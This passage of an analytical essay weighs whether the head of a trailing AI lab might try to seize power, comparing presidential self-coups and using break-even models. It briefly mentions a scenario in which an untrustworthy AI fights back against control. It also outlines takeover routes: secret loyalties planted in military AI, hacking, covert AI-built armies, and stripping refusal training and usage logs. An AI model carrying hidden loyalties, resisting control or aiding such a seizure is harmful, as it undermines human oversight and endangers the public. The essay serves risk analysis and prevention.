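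On balance, the studies suggest that politicians make decisions much as other people do. *In "A League of Their Own?"* compared 211 Dutch local politicians with 260 students and found their judgements and decisions much alike. Vis and Stolwijk also describe a meta-analysis by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, who compared how elites and ordinary people responded to the same experimental treatments and found few differences. Those he did find were typically in attitudes, and arose mostly because elites were older, better educated and more often male.

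A leader's general willingness to take risks could matter a good deal. Heß, von Scheve and colleagues (2013), in *Members of German Federal Parliament More Risk-Loving Than General Population*, surveyed the Bundestag in late 2011 and found its members far more willing to take risks than average people, and more willing than the self-employed. People who stand for election or start technology companies have chosen careers in which most people fail. They may be more willing to gamble to begin with, and losses may then make them more willing still, as they ordinarily do with other people.

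None of these politicians stood to lose their own seat by answering, and none of the questions involved breaking the law.

### Presidents who broke the constitution

In a *self-coup*, a leader who came to office lawfully uses that office to take unconstitutional powers, for example by closing the legislature or refusing to leave after an election. Two presidents who were in trouble recently attempted self-coups, and both attempts failed within hours.

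Yoon Suk Yeol, the president of South Korea, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. The opposition had kept control of the National Assembly in the April election and was cutting his budget and impeaching his officials, and his approval rating had sunk to around 20%. Soldiers entered the Assembly building, but 190 of the 300 members got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. In February 2026 a Seoul court found him guilty of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison.

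Yoon's position was poor but not desperate. If he had done nothing, he would probably have spent the remaining two-plus years of his term blocked and unpopular, which is much better than life in prison. S was well above F, so gambling for resurrection doesn't explain the attempt. Prospect theory could explain it if he measured his position against the authority he thought a president should have. He may also have misjudged the odds, if he expected the soldiers to keep the legislators out. He also told the country that he was protecting it from "anti-state forces". If he believed that, he would have put a very low value on waiting, whatever his own prospects were.

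Pedro Castillo, the president of Peru, was much closer to losing office. Prosecutors were investigating him for corruption, and on 7 December 2022 Congress was due to vote on removing him, its third attempt in his 16 months in power. Shortly before the vote he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and would rule by decree. His ministers resigned, the armed forces and police refused to support him, and Congress removed him that afternoon with 101 votes. Police arrested him on his way to the Mexican embassy. In November 2025 Peru's Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison for conspiring to commit rebellion.

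Castillo may not have needed this gamble. Removal took 87 votes, and it was far from certain that his opponents had them before he went on television. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he valued staying in office at 100, removal followed by a corruption trial at −100 and a failed self-coup at −200. If removal was certain, the value of not gambling, S, was −100, and a self-coup was worth trying with a 33% chance of success. If he had an even chance of surviving the vote, S was 0 and he needed a 67% chance. A leader who wrongly believes that defeat is certain will therefore accept much worse odds than the real situation justifies. A lab head could make the same mistake by believing that a race is lost when it is still open.

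Thirty years earlier, another president of Peru, Alberto Fujimori, had succeeded at almost exactly what Castillo tried to do. He too was fighting with a legislature he didn't control, and he closed Congress in April 1992. Unlike Castillo, he had the army's support, with its tanks in the streets, and polls found that most Peruvians approved. He stayed in power until 2000.

Ferdinand Marcos is harder to classify. He declared martial law in the Philippines in September 1972, a little over a year before the end of the last term the constitution allowed him. He was about to lose power, so S was falling, but he still commanded an army that obeyed him, so his chance of success was high. In the argument about losing lab heads, a falling S usually comes with a lower chance of success, because whatever makes a person a loser also tends to weaken them. A deadline is an exception, because it takes away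 a leader's future in power without taking away the means of holding on to it. The head of a lab that is being overtaken may for a while be in the same position, still in charge of excellent systems but able to foresee when a rival's will be better.

Leaders in a weak position sometimes manage to keep power. In June 1975 an Indian court voided Indira Gandhi's election to parliament, and within two weeks she had obtained a state of emergency, jailed her opponents and begun 21 months of rule by decree. The police and the civil service obeyed her. Jair Bolsonaro failed to stay in power after losing Brazil's 2022 election. The heads of the army and air force declined to join his plot, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for it.

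In all of these cases, the outcome depended on whether people with guns obeyed the leader, who had formal authority over them at least when the planning began. The head of an AI company starts without that authority.

### The leaders who went home

The cases of Castillo, Gandhi and Bolsonaro are famous because somebody tried to keep power unlawfully, so they can't show how likely leaders about to lose power are to try it. Most leaders who lose elections in established democracies leave office on the appointed day, as Carter did after losing in 1980, and their cases get little attention.

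A complete list of self-coups would not fix this, because we also need to know how many leaders were about to lose power and did not attempt one. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 leaders attempt a self-coup, and that seven of the ten were about to lose power. If 200 of the 1,000 were ever in that position, the rate among them is 3.5%, against less than 0.4% for everyone else. But if 700 were, the rate is 1% in both groups, and being about to lose power makes no difference. The number who were in that position and made no attempt is surely large, since nearly every leader who doesn't die in office has to leave it at some point.

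Deciding who was losing is difficult for a second reason. After a failed self-coup, journalists and prosecutors search the leader's last months for motives, and they will generally find falling polls, hostile legislators or a criminal investigation. Nobody searches as hard through the last months of a president who retired. McDermott's Shah case has the same problem on a smaller scale. To avoid it, a researcher would have to classify every leader's position from records made before anyone knew what the leader would do, and only then check who attempted a self-coup.

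The failures also don't show how most attempts would go, because leaders who can see that the army will refuse mostly don't ask it. Those who go ahead either have good odds or misjudge bad ones. The argument about lab heads needs people who knowingly stake their freedom on a long shot, say a 5% chance, and they are hard to find in the record of attempts. Yoon and Castillo seem more like people who thought their orders would work.

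### What leaders expect after office

What happens to leaders after they lose power varies greatly between countries. Carter went back to Georgia. When Castillo made his announcement, one former president of Peru was in prison and another was fighting extradition from the United States. Two of Yoon's recent predecessors had gone to prison, and as a prosecutor he had helped investigate one of them.

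Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans argue in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) that how leaders expect to lose office affects whether they start a conflict more than how likely they are to lose it. Leaders who feared being removed by force, which often leads to exile, prison or death, were more likely to start international conflicts, but those who expected to leave through an election or at the end of a term were not. A lab head whose board is about to dismiss them is in the second group.

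Safe exile is a middle course in which a leader gives up power but keeps everything else. Krcmaric contrasts Idi Amin's comfortable retirement with Muammar Gaddafi's fight to the death, and thinks the rise of international justice explains the difference. In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, on a Spanish warrant, and governments agreed to set up the International Criminal Court. After that, leaders responsible for atrocities couldn't count on being left alone abroad. Krcmaric found that these leaders became much less likely to go into exile, while other leaders did not change in the same way. He also found that civil wars lasted longer when leaders had atrocities to answer for. The comparison with other leaders helps to rule out a general change after 1998 as the cause, but it can't rule out every other explanation.

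He also found that the threat of punishment, which trapped leaders who had already ordered atrocities, made other leaders less likely to order them.

The break-even rule makes it possible to say how bad the trap is. Let a successful seizure be worth 100, a quiet exit 0, and punishment −P. Someone who has done nothing wrong needs a chance of success of

P/(100 + P).

Now take someone who has already begun to plot and who, if they stop, still has a probability d of being caught and punished just as harshly. Stopping is worth −dP to them, so they need only

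(1 − d) × P/(100 + P).

| Penalty P | Needed by someone who has done nothing | Needed by a plotter with an 80% chance of punishment anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80% | 16% |
| 900 | 90% | 18% |

More than doubling the penalty raises the plotter's threshold by two percentage points. No penalty, however harsh, can raise it above 1 − d, the plotter's chance of getting away with it if they stop, which is 20% here.

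Leniency works much better on this person. If a promise of mercy cut the chance of punishment after stopping from 80% to 20%, the threshold at a penalty of 400 would rise from 16% to 64%. But making a plot safer to abandon also makes it safer to begin. South Korea has some experience of this problem. In 1996, a court there sentenced Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had seized power in 1979 and 1980, to death. An appeal court reduced the sentence to life, and by the end of 1997 he had been pardoned and freed. It is impossible to know whether Yoon thought about that precedent, but anyone planning martial law in Seoul could have.

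The promise of a safe exit works better if it covers only people who stop early and tell someone, because those who carry on still face the full penalty. Whoever makes the promise must also be able to keep it. In 1986, after crowds and part of the army had turned against him, Marcos accepted an American offer of refuge and flew to Hawaii. If a lab head has only lost a race, a comfortable exit offered by the board may be enough, but no board can grant immunity from prosecution to one who has already begun trying to seize power.

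## What the head of a losing AI lab could do

Unlike a president who tries to keep power unlawfully, a lab head can't give orders to soldiers and would have to rely on AI systems. If the lab is losing, somebody else has better ones. That casts doubt on premise 5, that a losing lab head has at least a small chance of success.

### Motive without means

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. In one, the armed forces' AI openly obeys a single person, which suits a head of state or a senior officer. A lab head could try the other three, but each requires much better AI than the defenders have:

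| Method | What the lab head needs | Problem for a trailing lab |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a secret loyalty in military systems | Armed forces that use the lab's AI, and auditors who can't find the loyalty | The armed forces can buy from the leading lab, and auditors can use its AI |
| Hack military systems | Far greater hacking ability than anyone else | The leading lab's AI may find and fix the flaws first |
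| Build an army in secret | Something close to a monopoly on AI that can design weapons and run factories | A trailing lab has no monopoly |

A lab's chance of seizing power depends on the gap between its AI and the best AI its opponents can use. The third-best lab might have systems that could have overwhelmed any government two years earlier, but still have almost no chance if today's government can get help from the best lab. The 1% variant in the worked example may therefore overstate a trailing lab's chances.

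The head of a losing lab could try to catch up by stealing a rival's model or algorithmic secrets. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise in which participants act as governments and AI companies. Such theft was among the most common events in the exercise. But theft only brings a lab level with the rival it stole from, and all three methods in the table require a lead.

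A trailing lab could also help someone who already has soldiers, such as a head of state planning a self-coup. He would need AI that obeys him, and might prefer a weaker lab that agrees to his terms to a stronger one that refuses. Forethought recommends that armed forces use AI from several independent companies, so that no single company can build a hidden loyalty into all of it. This is sensible, but it would also bring weaker labs into military work. The lab head would be an accomplice in someone else's coup, and might gain little from it.

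The head of a leading lab would have better means of seizing power than the head of a losing one, but no lost race to reverse. Other motives, such as fear of the government or a sense of entitlement, could still tempt them.

### The overtaken lab

Like Marcos near the end of his last term, the head of an overtaken lab might have both the motive and the means to seize power while the lab's AI is still among the best. A secret loyalty that the lab had planted in military systems would still work after the lab lost its lead. But auditors could soon use the rival's better AI to look for it, so the head would have a reason to act quickly.

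How strong a reason depends on the chance of regaining the lead. Suppose, as in the worked example, that winning the race is worth 100, losing it 0 and a failed seizure −50, and that ruling is worth 600. If the lab head holds back and has a chance r of regaining first place, S is 100r. By expected value, the choice comes out as follows:

| Chance that a seizure succeeds | Value of an attempt | Attempt it if the chance of regaining the lead is below |
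|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 80% |
| 10% | 15 | 15% |
| 5% | −17.5 | Never |

If failure is worth −400 instead, none of these attempts is worthwhile, even for someone with no hope of recovery. An attempt is therefore worthwhile only if the odds are fairly good now and the lab head has little hope of catching up later and does not fear the punishment too much.

Recent experience suggests that a losing lab usually has some hope of catching up. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) write in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that labs change places on the leaderboards every month. They argue against the idea of a race between the United States and China, but much of their evidence concerns companies. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering,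 and kept its methods secret. Knowing that the approach worked was enough for competitors to pursue it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Companies also train their models on the answers of rivals' models. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

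If rivals can copy an advance within months, a lab can easily lose its lead, but it is also unlikely to get far enough ahead to overpower a state. An overtaken lab is most dangerous if it had a very large lead and lost it quickly, and fast copying makes that less likely.

AI that improves itself could change this. Forethought argues that once AI does most AI research, being a few months behind could mean an enormous gap in ability. Arbel and Tokson expect that competitors could still catch up, because of diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Faster progress across the industry doesn't show that one lab would pull ahead, because all the labs could speed up together.

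Timing is a bigger problem for the window. Progress fast enough to open a large gap would probably also close the window within weeks or months. Planting a loyalty and waiting for armies to adopt the system could take years, so an overtaken lab head would need to have started while still winning, before the race gave them a motive. Hacking could be quicker, but it depends most directly on having better AI than the defenders at the time of the attack.

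A government could also suddenly turn a front-runner into a loser. In AI Futures Project's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three American labs are about a month apart. After the leading lab's AI turns out to be untrustworthy, the president uses emergency powers to make the lab sell most of its computing power to a competitor. The head of a lab in that position would lose first place while still knowing a great deal about the country's most capable systems. But officials who had just forced the sale would be watching the lab closely. In the scenario, the AI fights back but the chief executive does not.

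### The gambles that compete with a seizure

A losing lab head has many other ways to gamble, most of them lawful:

| Gamble | How it could help | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Spend heavily on chips and training | A much better model | Large losses, and perhaps a sale of the company |
| Merge with another company | More money, data or customers | Less control for the lab head |
| Hire a rival's researchers | Knowledge, and a weaker rival | Expensive staff who may leave again |
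| Do fewer safety checks | Earlier releases | Accidents, lawsuits and lost trust |
| Release a model openly | Outside developers, and lower prices for rivals' products | Competitors can build on it |
| Sue a rival | Delay or damages | Legal costs |
| Appeal to the government | Contracts, or limits on the leader | Rules that also bind the trailing lab |

A lab head can try several of these, and can usually still try the others if one fails. Five independent gambles that each had a 10% chance of restoring first place would together have a 41% chance. Real gambles are not independent and each uses up resources, so the true figure would be lower, but trying several is still better than a single attempt to seize power that has a 5% chance of success and leads to prison if it fails.

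These gambles can also do serious harm. Skipping safety checks or openly releasing a dangerous model could cause a disaster, and the head of a losing lab could do either without accomplices willing to commit treason.

Appeals to government deserve the most attention, because governments have the force that a lab lacks. In the Intelligence Rising games, where each side was usually a bloc of companies and governments from the same country, the losing side often used military action to stop the winning side from deploying its most powerful AI. This is weak evidence of how often states would do the same, because it comes from the recollections of three people who ran the games, and the players risked nothing real. But it suggests that a losing lab could provoke its own government into a violent gamble by persuading it that a foreign rival is about to win.

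### What trailing labs did in 2025 and 2026

xAI, the lab that Elon Musk founded in 2023, gives the fullest record of a trailing lab's choices. In March 2025 it bought the social network X, which Musk also owned, for $33 billion in shares. In February 2026 SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI. According to Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, Musk's main stated reason was to put data centres in space, an idea that nobody had yet shown to work. Built In's *Is SpaceX’s xAI Acquisition a Moonshot or a Bailout?* raised the less flattering possibility in its title. Either way, xAI gained a much richer parent, and staff learned that most of their jobs would be unaffected.

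In June SpaceX agreed to buy the company behind Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, for $60 billion. The Decoder (2026) reported that the purchase was meant to help the "struggling" xAI division catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. SpaceX paid in its own shares, and Nusca (2026), in *SpaceX will officially acquire Cursor for $60 billion*, put the value of SpaceX at $2.64 trillion, so the deal risked a little over 2% of the company. It looks more like the expansion of the large Japanese shipbuilders, which were secure enough to take risks when profits fell, than like a last gamble by a company close to failure.

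A month earlier SpaceX had leased all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 chips, to Anthropic. Three months before that, Musk had called Anthropic "evil", according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). xAI had built more capacity than its chatbot's users needed, and the lease earned income from idle chips shortly before SpaceX sold shares to the public. Musk later wrote that SpaceX could take the computers back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm.

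For a trailing lab, leasing computers to a front-runner is close to the opposite of a desperate gamble. It helps the rival stay ahead, but the trailing lab's owner also earns money when the rival does well, which raises S in the break-even rule.

Meta also spent heavily after its models fell behind. In 2025 it paid about $14 billion for a large stake in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI group, and offered researchers at rival labs very large pay packages. It has since launched an AI agent called Muse.

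These moves show that losing labs had expensive lawful options and used them. They don't suggest that anyone involved wants to seize power. They are also poor evidence that losing makes lab heads gamble, because the labs in front spent just as freely. OpenAI, for example, had an operating loss of nearly $21 billion on revenue of $13 billion in 2025, according to financial statements that Nusca describes.

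### Safety at trailing and leading labs

If losing labs take more risks with safety, their independent safety ratings should be lower. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.67, OpenAI 2.31 and Google DeepMind 2.08 in December 2025. xAI came next, well behind at 1.17, and Meta scored 1.10. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East (2026) reported that by July 2026 Anthropic was almost unchanged at 2.66, but xAI had fallen to 0.65, a failing grade.

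The labs at the front of the race therefore also score best on safety. But the trailing labs moved in different directions. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI's score fell after it joined a rich parent company, so a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the drop. The index relies on public information and what companies choose to provide, so a lab can score badly because it is secretive or because it is careless.

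The leading labs have loosened their commitments too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed promises to pause if their systems passed certain danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

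A clause like OpenAI's makes sense for a single company, because the company's caution achieves less once a rival has released something equally dangerous. But the clause lets the least careful lab affect the others, much as the least careful player does in Polborn's model.

### Accomplices have their own reasons

Even a desperate lab head with good AI may need help. In 2025 Forethought judged that building a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system would take so much technical work that somebody would probably notice. Suppose a plan has a 5% chance of success if it stays secret, but ten people must know about it and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 35%, which cuts the plan's chance of success to 1.7%.

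These people are not in the lab head's position. An engineer at a losing lab can often take a job at the winning one, perhaps for more money. For that engineer, losing the race is a setback at work, and S is high. A director who joined the board last year may never have expected the company to come first, and directors can dismiss a chief executive whose plans alarm them. People who own valuable shares have a fortune to protect. When SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, each of its four founders held a 4.5% stake worth $2.7 billion.

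Staff have already objected publicly to conduct that is legal. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes how Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning while keeping his job. Staff would probably react more strongly to a coup. But if the people with the most doubts or the best job offers leave a losing lab first, its head may end up with a smaller and more loyal staff.

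A plotter would also struggle to convince accomplices that they would be rewarded. Forethought points out that once a new ruler has AI systems that can do every job, those systems can replace even the ruler's closest allies. An engineer who helps build them could be useless to the ruler within a year, and would have no court to enforce the ruler's promise. Accomplices would therefore risk most of the punishment if the plot failed, without being able to count on a reward if it succeeded.

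AI may eventually remove this protection. If AI systems do nearly all of a lab's research, a chief executive could order them to insert a loyalty without any engineer knowing. Forethought recommends training AI to refuse such orders and keeping records of how people inside a lab use it, though a determined chief executive might remove both safeguards. The front-runner will probably be the first to automate its research this fully. A trailing lab would need human accomplices for longer, which is another reason to think its head has worse odds.

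### What a losing lab head keeps

Losing the AI race has not so far meant ruin. Musk still controls SpaceX, one of the most valuable companies in the United States. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, two trailing labs merge to catch up with the leader. Shareholders in the smaller lab receive 40% of the new company, and that lab's chief executive becomes president.

Several companies may also prosper at once. Arbel and Tokson argue that customers switch easily between AI models and care about price, speed and reliability as well as intelligence, which leaves room for a second or third company. In the Intelligence Rising games, several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time.

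But money may not make up for lost influence. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company can do more to move its competitors towards safer practices when it leads, though it keeps some influence when it is behind. A lab head who cares about how AI turns out may therefore see second place as a loss for everyone, which a large shareholding would do little to offset. S could be much lower for them if they thought the winner was reckless.

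### Making defeat easier to accept

A better outcome for the loser has the most effect on long shots. If an attempt has a chance p of success, each point added to S raises the prize needed to justify it by 1/p points, which is 20 points at a 5% chance and 2 points at a 50% chance.

In the worked example, suppose a merger or other arrangement raises the value of losing from 0 to 50. By expected value, the G that the losing lab head needs rises from 850 to 1,850. By prospect theory, it rises from 437 to about 1,600 for someone who still measures outcomes from first place. The proportional increase is larger under prospect theory because the arrangement reduces the certain loss that made this person more willing to gamble.

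The best-known promise of this kind is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in late June 2026, but its status had become doubtful. Two months earlier, Altman (2026) had set out the company's guiding principles in *Our principles* and, as Euronews (2026) noted, did not mention stepping aside. He did expect periods in which OpenAI would need to work with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but a promise to cooperate on particular problems is much weaker than a promise to stop competing.

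Even at full strength, the clause would help only in some cases. OpenAI would judge for itself whether the leading project was careful enough, and a lab head who is losing to a hated rival would be inclined to decide that it wasn't. The clause also does not oblige the winner to accept help or give the loser anything in return. An agreement in which each lab promised the others shares, jobs or a say in important decisions would do more to raise S. The labs would have to make it while each still thought it might lose, because a company certain of winning has little reason to sign.

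Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *windfall clause* in 2020. A company that adopts it promises in advance to give away, for the benefit of humanity, part of any profits that amount to a substantial share of the world economy. This could reassure a lab head who fears that a rival will keep all the benefits of AI, but it does little for one who minds losing control or status.

Antitrust law complicates any agreement between competitors. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging that they agreed to slow down AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would require an antitrust waiver. A plan to share the winnings could attract a similar lawsuit.

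### Whether slowing the race helps the loser

In September 2026 Amodei called for *pacing*, or slowing the development of more capable AI so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing "commercial advantage". That reassures the leading lab, but the head of a trailing lab could read it as a plan to make the current ranking permanent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race at the time. Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI nevertheless responded favourably. A trailing lab can have good reason to support a slowdown if it expects the leading lab to slow down more.

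The effect of pacing rules on a laggard depends on what the rules limit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating the time at which AI above a specified level of capability is developed. If companies have to stop at that level, the leader gets there first and waits, which eases the laggard's loss because the others can catch up. If every lab must instead slow down in the same proportion, the race lasts longer and a lab that is behind stays behind for longer.

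Amodei's proposal of November 2026 could help a losing lab catch up or leave it just as far behind. It would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, a lab two months behind could catch up during the waiting period. If the rule covers any model that is much better than the same company's last one, every lab has to wait and the gap remains.

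Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* how long such steps would delay AI progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day waiting period on its own, which would delay automation by about two weeks if companies kept it up throughout. It has also put off training its next large model by at least six weeks, which Lifland expects to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These estimates do not show which lab would reach each milestone first, but they suggest that Anthropic's voluntary steps give its rivals little time to catch up.

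Two other parts of Amodei's plan would affect a seizure more directly. Outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside every frontier lab, so a plotter would have to deceive people whose careers do not depend on the company. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The government could also block the training or release of a model it considered too dangerous. That power would make a seizure harder, but it would also let officials take first place away from a front-runner, whose head might then have the motive and the means to seize power. Amodei wants a clearly defined process for such decisions, to avoid arbitrary or secret judgements. A lab head who can see why the government blocked a model, and what would get it approved, has less reason to treat the loss as final.
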